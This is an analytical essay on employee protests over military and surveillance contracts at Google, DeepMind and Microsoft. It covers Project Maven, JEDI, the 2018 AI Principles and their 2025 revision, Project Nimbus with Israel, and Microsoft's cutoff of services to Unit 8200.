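On Friday 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019 (Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). That afternoon the organisers emailed everyone who had signed the petition, saying that "Today was big" and that Greene had ruled out similar Pentagon contracts (Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts*, 2018). Within a week Google published its AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons.

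Google left Maven more slowly and less completely than the celebrations implied. The petitioners had wanted it to cancel at once, but it worked on Maven for nine more months, and its algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended. Then, in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Google's senior vice president Kent Walker told staff that another company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's ethics review had approved this arrangement. The Maven team also kept using Google's algorithms, which a different company maintained until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work.

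### Why Google gave way

By the rule set out earlier, Google had good reason to withdraw. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in about $110 billion in 2017, so the $15 million contract was worth little more than an hour's revenue.

The expected loss from protest was large by comparison. The roughly 4,000 signers were about 5% of Alphabet's approximately 85,000 employees, more than ten times the share who signed the letter supporting Anthropic's limits in February 2026. AI specialists were scarce, and every company that might poach them could read about the dispute. Staff could also find each other easily because Google had not yet closed its internal forums.

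The Pentagon did not punish Google. Some defence officials called the company "unpatriotic", and General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, criticised firms that worked in China but would not work for the US military. But the department mostly tried to win its critics over. An internal memo of 28 June 2018, quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, read: "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative." The Pentagon gave its new AI centre disaster response as an early project and asked an advisory board of technology executives to draft ethical principles, five of which it adopted in February 2020. The dispute also interrupted, at least for a while, an internal discussion about telling weapons engineers more clearly that Pentagon policy did not ban autonomy.

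The weak point in this account is the potential future business, which was large. If executives had fully believed in the $250 million a year and a good chance at JEDI, they would have had strong reasons to stay in Project Maven. They may have doubted both, or something other than the employees may have changed their minds.

Bad publicity is the most plausible rival explanation for Google's withdrawal. Li feared it months before any employee protested. City A.M.'s *Google backtracks over controversial military drone project Maven* reports that Greene told staff Google would not have chosen Maven again given the backlash inside the company and among the public. But much of that publicity came from staff, who talked to reporters, leaked documents and resigned. Without them, the press might have covered Maven only briefly, as an obscure subcontract.

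The protest was probably the main reason Google left Project Maven, though it succeeded against a contract that Google could do without. Google may simply have let a minor pilot expire, which is easier than breaking a contract. However, Greene had been pushing hard to sell cloud services to the government, and the Pentagon had just given Maven another $100 million, so Google was leaving a growing account. The timing also suggests that the employees changed the company's mind. In mid-May Gizmodo still judged that the pressure had done little to sway Google, and the reversal came about two weeks after the resignations. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018), published in the New York Times, reported that Google was hoping to head off a rebellion.

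### Google drops out of JEDI

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, just before bids were due. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its new AI Principles, and that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications. It added that it would have bid for some of the work if the Pentagon had divided the contract among several suppliers.

Employees had some influence on the second reason too, though it sounds purely technical. Maven had been speeding up Google's certification, and Google was now leaving the project. In June 2018, Bloomberg also reported that nine engineers had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would keep a customer's data on physically separate machines. Google needed it to compete for sensitive government work, but a senior executive agreed to postpone it. The nine engineers may have done as much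 to keep Google out of JEDI as the thousands who signed the petition.

Google's withdrawal from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract, is weaker evidence of employee power than Maven. The Pentagon planned to choose a single winner, and most observers expected it to be Amazon, which already ran a cloud for US intelligence agencies. Google gave up only a small chance of winning, and citing its principles made the withdrawal look better. It also remained interested in Pentagon cloud work. When the Pentagon replaced JEDI with a contract shared among four companies, Google bid and won a share in December 2022.

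### What the military lost

Pentagon officials argued that a boycott by the best engineers would make war more dangerous but no less automated. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, told the Center for Public Integrity that the department would go ahead regardless and pay "somebody who is far less capable" to build a worse product, which could put troops at risk.

Kraus recounts that after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, one member of the Maven team blamed the deaths on Google's resistance, which had supposedly delayed the use of AI on drone video. Better software might have helped, since a military review later found that a child was visible in the footage about two minutes before the strike. But the same review blamed confirmation bias among the people involved, who had already decided that they were following a terrorist, so some of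 them might also have ignored software that correctly identified the child. The strike also took place more than two years after Google's contract ended, and the Pentagon had kept using Google's algorithms for part of that time. The claim therefore depends on guesses about how good Maven would have become with Google's help. More efficient targeting can also lead commanders to order more strikes, so it is unclear whether a faster Maven would have saved civilian lives overall.

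Replacements were easy to find. After Google's announcement, more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over the work. Microsoft and Amazon also worked on Maven. Cukor called Palantir, whose software had impressed him in Afghanistan, and asked it to build the display he had once wanted from Google. Palantir developed a pilot over six months in competition with other companies. The pilot became the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on a single digital map.

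Google's departure gave an opening to Palantir, which was much less likely to face a staff revolt. Palantir had sued the Army in 2016 to get its software considered, and its business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down. One person who worked on the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life".

The system spread quickly once the United States began helping Ukraine against Russia's invasion in 2022. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to pass the Ukrainians "points of interest", a euphemism for possible targets, and sent 267 on its busiest day. NATO bought its own version in 2025. Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland signed a contract for the software in November 2026.

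Spending on Maven also grew. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for the system worth up to $480 million. A year later it raised the ceiling by $795 million to prepare for rising demand (DefenseScoop's *'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract to more than*, 2025). That brought the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, about 85 times Google's original $15 million, although the system now does far more than label video. The Pentagon also asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven in fiscal 2027 alone (DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond 'fragmented'*, 2026). In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, a status meant to give it stable funding. By then every US combatant command was using it (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon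 to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026).

The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran began. Pentagon officials gave these figures at a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). One official, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Stanley promotes the system, and Manson cautioned that a high pace of strikes is not necessarily due to AI. She also reported that the military was using Maven with Anthropic's Claude in Iran, so the programme Google's staff had opposed was again using the work of a leading AI developer.

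Google's exit at most delayed Maven. Nobody has measured any delay, and Maven's early troubles had other causes, including old military computer systems and sceptical users. The protest did not stop the Pentagon from using AI for targeting, as some employees had wanted. It was more successful for employees who wanted no part in that work themselves, although Google's classified agreement of 2026 has since weakened that achievement.

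### Protests that did not stop a deal

Microsoft employees tried to repeat the success within days of Google's withdrawal from JEDI. In an anonymous open letter, they urged the company not to bid and asked what its AI principles would mean if it did. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied in a blog post that the company would keep supplying the US military, and that it could contribute to the debate over military AI only if it took part. He said employees who objected could ask to work on something else. Microsoft bid despite the protest and won JEDI in October 2019. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon.

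Smith's offer of a transfer was a clever answer to protest. It removed the employees' strongest argument, their personal reason for refusing military work, and left the company free to sell to the military. Manson told Hendrix that many companies adopted this approach and that it satisfied only some employees.

In February 2019 Microsoft employees protested again, over a $479 million Army contract to adapt the company's HoloLens augmented-reality headset for soldiers. The headset lays digital images over the wearer's view, and the Army wanted a version that would make its troops more lethal. The employees wrote that they had not signed up to develop weapons, and that engineers who had worked on HoloLens for architects or surgeons had lost the power to decide what they were building. About 50 people signed the letter at first, and eventually a few hundred did. Chief executive Satya Nadella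 answered that Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions that democracies elect to protect their freedom.

The Army followed up in 2021 with a production deal worth up to $22 billion. Technical problems, including headsets that gave some soldiers headaches and nausea, did more damage to the project than the protest had. In 2025 Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril, a defence technology company.

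In June 2018, Amazon employees asked chief executive Jeff Bezos to stop selling Rekognition, the company's facial recognition software, to police, and to stop providing cloud services to Palantir because of its work for US immigration authorities. About 450 people signed the request, according to one of the organisers. Amazon kept selling the software to police, and Bezos said that October that the country would be in trouble if large technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition in June 2020, two years after the employees raised the issue, but it took the much larger nationwide protests over the murder of George Floyd to change the policy. IBM and Microsoft made similar announcements during those protests.

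| Protest | Known signatures | Value of the deal at the time | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | $15 million over 18 months | Let the contract lapse |
| Microsoft, JEDI, 2018 | Not published | Up to $10 billion over ten years | Bid and won |
| Microsoft, HoloLens, 2019 | A few hundred | $479 million | Kept the contract |
| Amazon, facial recognition, 2018 | About 450 | Not published | Kept selling |

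Maven drew the largest known number of signatures and had by far the smallest contract of those with a published value, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison which mattered more. The arguments company leaders made probably mattered too. Nadella and Bezos defended military sales as a democratic duty, which would have made a retreat embarrassing. Greene defended Maven as small and harmless, which became hard to maintain once employees learned how much her sales team hoped to earn from it.

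## Google's written limits on military AI and their removal

On 7 June 2018, six days after staff heard that Google would leave Project Maven, the company published its AI Principles. Leaving Maven had settled only one contract, and Google wanted the Principles to govern future ones too. It called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They included a list of banned uses, which Google removed in February 2025.

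### What the 2018 list ruled out

After seven general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, came four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance tools that violate "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

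The ban on harmful technology allowed exceptions if Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. Employees who thought Google should stay out of the business of war had won a ban on weapons, but Google could still work for military customers.

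The phrase "principal purpose" narrowed the ban a good deal. A missile's guidance software exists to injure people, so the ban clearly covered it. Maven is harder to place, because Google described it as non-offensive while its backers in the Pentagon wanted it for targeting. Rented computing power and general-purpose models have no single principal purpose, so Google could sell them to a unit that selects targets and still say it had kept its word. The words "or implementation" might support a stricter reading, in which the ban covers a general tool once a customer makes it part of a weapon, but Google could apply that reading only if it knew what the customer had done. Fortune (2018) pointed out that it was unclear which weapons counted and whose norms on surveillance applied.

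Google named nobody to enforce the list and set no procedure for changing it. By 2023, the published list included a sentence that was not in the original announcement: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

The list still had some influence. Google cited the Principles when it withdrew from the JEDI competition, though it had other reasons too. Employees also gained a better argument, because they could object that a military deal broke the company's own rules without having to persuade executives that it was wrong. But executives could reply that the deal complied, and nobody outside the company could check.

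### DeepMind's condition of sale

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to the magazine TIME. A later TIME article describes the promise as a clause in the contract that co-founder Demis Hassabis had insisted on. The promise was much broader than the 2018 list that Google's protesters won, because it covered military uses that Google later allowed, such as cybersecurity and recruitment, and applied no matter how general the technology was.

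DeepMind's leaders had hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used their work. The board met once. Google's AI Principles, a weaker policy that protesters had won, soon replaced it, at least in practice.

DeepMind then lost much of its separation from the rest of the company. Its leaders failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain. Google Cloud included DeepMind's technology in products it sold to governments and armed forces, including Israel's defence ministry. In April 2024 a DeepMind employee told TIME that the laboratory no longer really made such decisions.

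Hassabis denies that he gave up the condition to keep access to Google's computing power, and says the world has become more dangerous. Whatever his reasons, the condition had a structural weakness, because once Google owned DeepMind, the people best placed to complain if Google breached it worked for Google.

The laboratory's position weakened again in August 2026, when Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations, works in California and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Engineers told Beatrice Nolan that DeepMind was losing some of its independence (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). Google disputes this and says the laboratory keeps its own leadership and research autonomy.

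### What Google agreed to in Project Nimbus

Google won Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel, in 2021, while the list of banned uses was in force. In December 2020 a company lawyer, Edward du Boulay, had warned executives that they would have to accept a non-negotiable contract that favoured the government. Israel could change the contract on its own, and Google would have almost no ability to sue over breaches of the rules on permitted uses. His email appears in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024).

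According to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), an internal risk report from January 2021 warned that Israel could use the services in human rights violations, including in the West Bank, and that Google would have "very limited visibility" into what its customers did. Google could not restrict what the defence ministry or the security agency moved onto its cloud, and customers could use the services for any purpose that was legal under the law applying to them. These terms are close to the "any lawful use" wording that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered into Pentagon contracts five years later.

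Google's human rights consultants, Business for Social Responsibility, recommended withholding AI tools from Israel's military, checking how customers used the service and writing the AI Principles into the contract. Google had withheld such tools from sensitive customers in other countries but did not do so in Israel, according to a New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. Israel did not add the Principles to the contract, which was a serious omission because they bound only Google and placed no obligation on Israel's defence ministry.

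Accounts differ on what Google got instead. The Times reported that Google could suspend customers who broke its terms of service or its acceptable use policy, which forbids breaking the law or undermining people's legal rights. But according to Israeli procurement documents, only an "adjusted" version of the terms applies, and the finance ministry told The Intercept that this version is confidential. A second internal Google report found that the government's requirements would override Google's terms wherever the two conflicted. A finance ministry lawyer told reporters that under the tender Google could not end the service.

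Both accounts could be right if Google is allowed to suspend a particular user, for example for spreading viruses, but must keep the service as a whole running. Google would then have little power over military use. According to the second report, the risk that Israel would break the acceptable use policy was relatively low because the policy was about harmful content, not how an army behaves. The report also said that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away".

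Google's lack of control may itself create a legal risk. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, told The Intercept that Google knew its products might contribute to abuses and that it would struggle to detect them. Courts have rarely considered whether supplying software can make a company complicit in war crimes, so the size of this risk is uncertain.

Google expected a modest $1.26 billion over seven years, including sales to local governments and health providers. The yearly average was about 0.07% of its 2021 revenue. But Google Cloud was far behind Amazon and Microsoft and wanted to establish itself with governments. An estimate in the January report was higher, at $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027 from a data centre that would also serve Israeli companies.

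### Staff objections and Google's account of Nimbus

In October 2021, months after Google had signed the Nimbus contract, Google and Amazon employees published an open letter against it. Common Dreams (2021) reported that nearly 100 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had initially signed, anonymously because they feared retaliation. Signatures later rose to more than 600 at Google and nearly 1,000 at Amazon, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy. The Google total was less than a sixth of that for the Maven petition, and Nimbus was not a short contract that Google could simply let expire.

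Opposition to Nimbus grew after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Two Google employees resigned over it in the spring of 2024, and others held the April sit-ins, after which Google dismissed about 50 people.

Google answered its critics mainly by playing down the military side of the contract. Pichai told Bloomberg that Nimbus was a tender from Israel's finance ministry, but KQED noted that the Israeli agency involved lists the defence ministry and the army as partners. In a statement published on 8 April 2024, Google said the contract served ministries "such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education".

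Days later, TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* described a draft contract dated 27 March. The defence ministry already had its own secure entry point to Google Cloud. Google would charge the ministry more than $1 million, after a 15% discount under Nimbus, for consulting to help more military units use the service. TIME found no evidence that the military used Google Cloud for targeting. But Google's statement defending Nimbus that summer referred only to "Israeli government ministries" and no longer gave civilian examples.

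Google's own forecasts are also hard to reconcile with a mainly civilian contract. It expected $525 million from Israel's defence ministry between 2021 and 2028, and $208 million from the rest of the central government. The ministry would thus provide about 72% of the central government's payments to Google.

Google has also said repeatedly that Nimbus is not "directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. This may be true in a narrow sense. According to the internal reports, the defence ministry and the security agency were expected to use Nimbus only for unclassified work, with a second contract, code-named Natrolite, for classified work. Google did not answer The Intercept's question about its part in Natrolite. But Google's statement about the aim of Nimbus does not limit how Israel may use it, and the procurement documents let Israel use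 any service in the catalogue for any purpose. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reports that Israel also requires state weapons makers to buy cloud services from the two companies.

Other leaked documents suggest that Google helped the Israeli military after the attack of 7 October 2023. According to Ynet's *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza*, Google employees worked to give the defence establishment access to Vertex, a platform for building and running AI. The defence ministry warned that it would turn to Amazon if Google was too slow. Google and Amazon were both suppliers under the same contract, so Israel could use each to put pressure on the other.

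At a staff meeting on 30 October 2024, an employee asked how Google made sure that Nimbus complied with the AI Principles. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered that everything on its public cloud was subject to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Those rules are separate from the AI Principles, and Israel had apparently replaced at least some of them with its own version.

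### The DeepMind letter of May 2024

In a letter on 16 May 2024, which TIME obtained, nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked the laboratory's leaders to uphold the AI Principles. They wrote that any involvement with armed forces or weapons makers damaged DeepMind's reputation for responsible AI, and stressed that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". That wording made it easier for people who disagreed about Israel to sign it. The employees asked the leaders to investigate claims that militaries and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and set up a new governance body to prevent such use in future.

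The signatories were about 5% of DeepMind's staff, roughly the same share as signed the Maven petition across Google's parent company. They had scarcer skills than most of the Maven signatories. But the people they wrote to did not control the contracts, which belonged to Google Cloud.

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, responded at a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers were legally bound by its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Her response did not address the employees' complaint, because a military can use a general-purpose model even if DeepMind designs nothing for weapons. Google employees had also told TIME that the company could see little of what government customers did, so it might not notice a breach of the terms.

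By August, Google had done none of the three things the employees asked for, according to four people with knowledge of the matter. The demand for a governance body was the most far-reaching because it would have created a body to enforce the Principles. Google rewrote the Principles less than nine months after the letter.

### Why Google removed the list

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced new AI Principles in Google's post *Responsible AI*. The new principles omitted the list of uses that Google would not pursue. The table compares that list with the text that replaced it, Google's *Our AI Principles*.

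| Subject | 2018 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | No mention |
| Surveillance | No tools that violate "internationally accepted norms" | No mention |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose conflicts with them | Human oversight and checks "to align with" them |
| Other harm | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks where there is a material risk of harm | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks for all models and applications |

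The post argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and international bodies had since published their own standards, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. It said that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

Hassabis gave further reasons for the change in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), but said "our values and our intent has not changed". He said that capable models, including Chinese and open-source ones, were now widely available and that Western democratic values were under threat. He considered Google "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely suited to do so, for example in defending against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons but noted that some countries were building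 them. He trusted Google's committees and senior staff to weigh difficult cases.

The case for helping democracies defend themselves is serious, but Hassabis's example does little to justify removing the list. The 2018 Principles already allowed cybersecurity work for the military and did not bar defences against biological attack. His point about availability is stronger. If an army can get a similar model elsewhere, Google's refusal prevents little harm. But the refusal also barely hinders the army, which weakens the claim that Google has a duty to supply it. That claim is strongest for services that few other companies could provide.

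Political pressure may have played a part. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing alone proves little, because Google had been moving towards military customers for years and the new Principles brought its policy closer to its business.

Critics said Google had replaced commitments with its own discretion. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the US privacy group EPIC, objected to the vague new language. Senator Markey's office (2025) complained in a 19 February letter to Pichai that the text no longer gave any guidelines on which technologies Google would or would not develop. A promise to weigh benefits against risks does not bind a company that wants the sale, does the weighing itself and need not publish the result.

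Google could answer that its old list also relied on judgment, and that nobody can draw the right lines years in advance. Its new approach can still lead it to refuse work, as when it left the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an ethics review in February 2026. But that refusal created no rule for later deals, and Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon two months later. It could weigh the benefits and risks of that agreement as a whole, but not of individual uses it would never see.

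In 2025, after Google had removed the bans, shareholders of its parent company, Alphabet, proposed an independent audit of whether military and surveillance customers were contributing to human rights abuses. Alphabet's board recommended voting against it and still cited the AI Principles as one reason no further oversight was necessary, according to The Intercept. The Principles' balancing test was still in place in September 2026, when ConductAtlas' *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks* recorded its wording.

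Nolan traces the later union drive at DeepMind to engineers' anger over the removal of the pledge. The drive's organisers want Google to restore it.

### What makes a written limit last

A lasting limit has to cover the products a company sells. The 2018 ban depended on a technology's purpose, which suited a distinct project like Maven much better than cloud computing or Gemini. DeepMind's 2014 condition avoided this problem by excluding all military use. A breach would also have been easier to prove, since a contract with a defence ministry is strong evidence by itself. But a ban that broad rules out work many objectors would accept, such as search and rescue. A company can instead ban particular uses, but only if it can find out how customers use its products.

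Someone also has to enforce the limit, preferably a person or body that does not profit from the sale. For Nimbus, the January 2021 report left final approval to Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, whose division would earn the revenue. DeepMind's ethics board might have acted as a check, but it met only once. Writing the limit into the customer's contract would help, because the supplier could then cite a breach when it suspended service. Even this depends on who settles disputes, and Israel has exclusive jurisdiction over Nimbus.

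Finally, the company has to lose something by removing the limit. Google could change the AI Principles without anyone else's consent, and it faced mostly criticism, which it could expect to fade. Its list of banned uses lasted less than seven years. A company finds it harder to drop a promise to an outside party that can enforce it. Israel's negotiators understood this better than Google's employees had in 2018. They made sure that the government's requirements prevailed over Google's terms, kept disputes under Israeli law, and could hold Google to the contract for up to 23 years.

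## How Microsoft came to cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft also bid for Project Nimbus but lost to Google and Amazon. GeekWire cites a Guardian report that the bid faltered because Microsoft would not accept all of Israel's demands. Microsoft kept selling to Israel's defence ministry under its standard terms, which it could still enforce. On 25 September 2025 it disabled some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency comparable to the US National Security Agency. It was apparently the first large US technology company to withdraw anything from the Israeli military since the Gaza war began.

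### The campaign before August 2025

After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Microsoft employees argued about it on company message boards, and more than 1,000 signed a petition asking the company to call for a ceasefire. In May 2024, some employees launched No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud platform. Its first demand, according to The New Arab, was that Microsoft stop selling cloud and AI services to Israel's military and government. The group also wanted Microsoft to disclose all its ties to Israel, call for a ceasefire and protect employees who spoke out.

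Reports put the group's staff petition at 1,500 or 2,000 signatures, probably because they counted at different times. In May 2025 an organiser told ScheerPost (2025) that signatures had doubled in the few weeks after a protest on 4 April. Arab News' *Fired employees accuse Microsoft of complicity in Gaza genocide* (2025) gave a total of more than 2,000 in late August, and *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military* (Alvarez, 2025) gave over 2,100 by the start of October. That is about 0.5% of the 400,000 employees and vendors on Microsoft's message board, a much smaller share than Google's Maven petition attracted. More than 200 employees also pledged not to work on support requests from the Israeli military.

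Press coverage helped the campaign grow. In January 2025 several outlets published leaked documents about the Israeli military's reliance on Microsoft, and in February the Associated Press reported that the military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Microsoft employees shared the AP article in a forum for questions to senior leaders, where more than a dozen asked whether the company was breaking its own principles, according to Fortune (2025).

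Protesters then began interrupting executives in public. The Guardian's *Microsoft faces growing unrest over role in Israel's war on Gaza* describes a staff meeting on 24 February at which five employees wore shirts that together spelled "Does Our Code Kill Kids, Satya?", addressed to chief executive Satya Nadella. In March and April, protesters disrupted two events for the company's 50th anniversary. On 19 May, software engineer Joe Lopez shouted at Nadella during the opening of Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference (Associated Press, *Microsoft fires worker who protested company's deal with Israeli military*, 2025). Microsoft dismissed several protesters. It also blocked internal emails containing words such as "Gaza", according to *Microsoft is reducing 'politically focused emails'* (Nolan, 2025).

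Four days before Lopez's protest, Microsoft published the results of its first review. It had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm, and said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms. The review did not cover the ministry's own servers or its government cloud, which other companies supply. Fortune noted that the statement appeared to be Microsoft's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war.

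Within a year, the campaign had won a review and some disclosure, but Microsoft had not withdrawn any service. The company also faced pressure from investors. In July, 60 of them, holding $80 million of Microsoft shares, asked it to examine how it monitored customers who misused its AI, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

### A million calls an hour

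On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'* describes how Unit 8200 used Azure to store phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

Israel controls the Palestinian phone networks and had long intercepted calls. Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, so officers had to choose their targets in advance. From 2022, the unit used a separate, specially secured area of Microsoft's Azure cloud to store calls by millions of people, usually for about a month. Officers could then listen to the earlier calls of anyone who came under suspicion. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500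 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of the data may have belonged to other units.

Three sources from the unit said the system had helped officers prepare airstrikes. One described listening to the calls of people near a target when planning a strike in a crowded area. Several insisted that the system had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis, although it gave no effective warning of 7 October. Israel's military said it acted in accordance with international law. After publication, the military added that Microsoft was not working with it, and never had, on storing or processing data. Microsoft's later findings about the ministry's use of its storage appear to contradict that denial.

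On 15 August Microsoft announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would lead a second review of the alleged surveillance, which Microsoft's terms prohibit. No Azure for Apartheid called the review a delaying tactic, according to The Guardian's *Microsoft launches inquiry into claims Israel used its tech for mass surveillance* (2025).

The group then stepped up its protests. Current and former employees and local activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle, and protested in kayaks outside executives' waterfront homes. In late August some of them held a sit-in in the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Smith told staff about the shutdown a month later.

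### What Microsoft disabled and what it kept selling

Smith wrote in the memo that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" specified subscriptions held by a unit of the defence ministry, including particular cloud storage and AI services. The memo did not name the unit, but *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) identified it as Unit 8200 and reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials the unit had violated the terms of service. Microsoft has not published a list of the subscriptions or said how much they were worth.

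Microsoft continued most of its business with the Israeli military. It still provided the ministry with software, professional services, and other cloud and AI services, and it kept working on Israel's cyber defence. Organisers told Alvarez that the Israeli military still had more than 600 Microsoft subscriptions. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups published a letter asking the company to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli authorities.

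The shutdown probably did little to interrupt the surveillance, because Unit 8200 had apparently largely stopped using the service by then. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the Guardian's finding that the unit hurriedly moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre after the August article, possibly to Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered questions about the move.

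This also made the decision less expensive for Microsoft. In 2023 the company expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to +972 Magazine, but by late September much of that revenue was probably already lost. Microsoft could hope to keep the rest of its business with the ministry, so it gave up far less than the campaign demanded.

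### Whether staff or reporters forced the decision

Organisers credit the decision to their escalating protests. Nisreen Jaradat, a dismissed employee, told Alvarez that without the escalation Microsoft would have gone on facilitating mass surveillance "in silence". In his memo, Smith instead thanked the Guardian and presented the decision as an application of the company's long-standing rules on privacy. This account suited Microsoft, because thanking the protesters would have encouraged more sit-ins. But it was also partly unflattering, since Smith admitted that reporters had found out things about a Microsoft customer that the company had not.

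The order of events suggests that the reporting prompted the second review, which Microsoft announced nine days after the article. Associated Press' *Microsoft reviewing Israeli military's use of its tech amid worker protests* (2025) shows that the headquarters protests began the following week, so they cannot have caused the review. They could still have affected how quickly Microsoft acted on what it found.

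The scope of Microsoft's decision also suggests that executives were not mainly trying to placate staff. The campaign wanted the company to end all Azure sales to Israel's military and government. Microsoft acted only against the unit in the Guardian's article, and it cited the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services as evidence. Executives might have disclosed more contracts or offered a broader concession if placating staff had been their main aim.

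Precise allegations also seem to have mattered more than publicity. The Associated Press had already found Azure subscriptions tied to Unit 8200 in internal Microsoft data, according to the Manila Bulletin (2025). Microsoft responded to that coverage with its May denial. The August article added what the unit was storing, where, and why. Microsoft could check those details against its records and a specific rule in its terms.

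The organisers' best evidence is about timing. Anna Hattle, another dismissed employee, told Alvarez that Microsoft published its first review on the same afternoon that the group sent its petition to executives, and that hours after the sit-in in Smith's office, he held a press conference there. The press conference looks like a response to protest. The review's timing is weaker evidence, because a review with dozens of interviews must have started well before that afternoon, and Microsoft had a reason to publish before Build opened four days later. Julius Shan, a former employee, argues that calling the police showed how seriously Microsoft took the threat to its business. But most companies would call the police about people occupying an executive's office, whatever they thought of the cause.

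The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) concludes that journalism and the legal review, not staff criticism or whistleblowing, triggered Microsoft's actions. This is too simple, because the journalism relied on leaked company documents and on sources inside Microsoft, and a leak by an employee is also a form of employee pressure. Nobody has shown, however, that those sources belonged to No Azure for Apartheid, and some of the most damaging details came from Israeli intelligence officers.

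The protesters depended on reporters just as much. Hattle told the Guardian in April 2025 that press articles had been "absolutely critical" to organising. Ibtihal Aboussad, an AI engineer who interrupted one of the anniversary events, called the Associated Press investigation her "last straw". She said she could not find out for herself whether her work was used in Gaza because Microsoft anonymised its contracts with the Israeli government.

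The reporting therefore best explains why Microsoft cut these services and not others. Fifteen months of petitions and disruption before the August article had not ended any service. The campaign probably did make it harder for Microsoft to respond with another brief denial, since staff had been challenging the first one for months and would have scrutinised the second. It is much harder to say whether the article would have been enough if employees had not protested.

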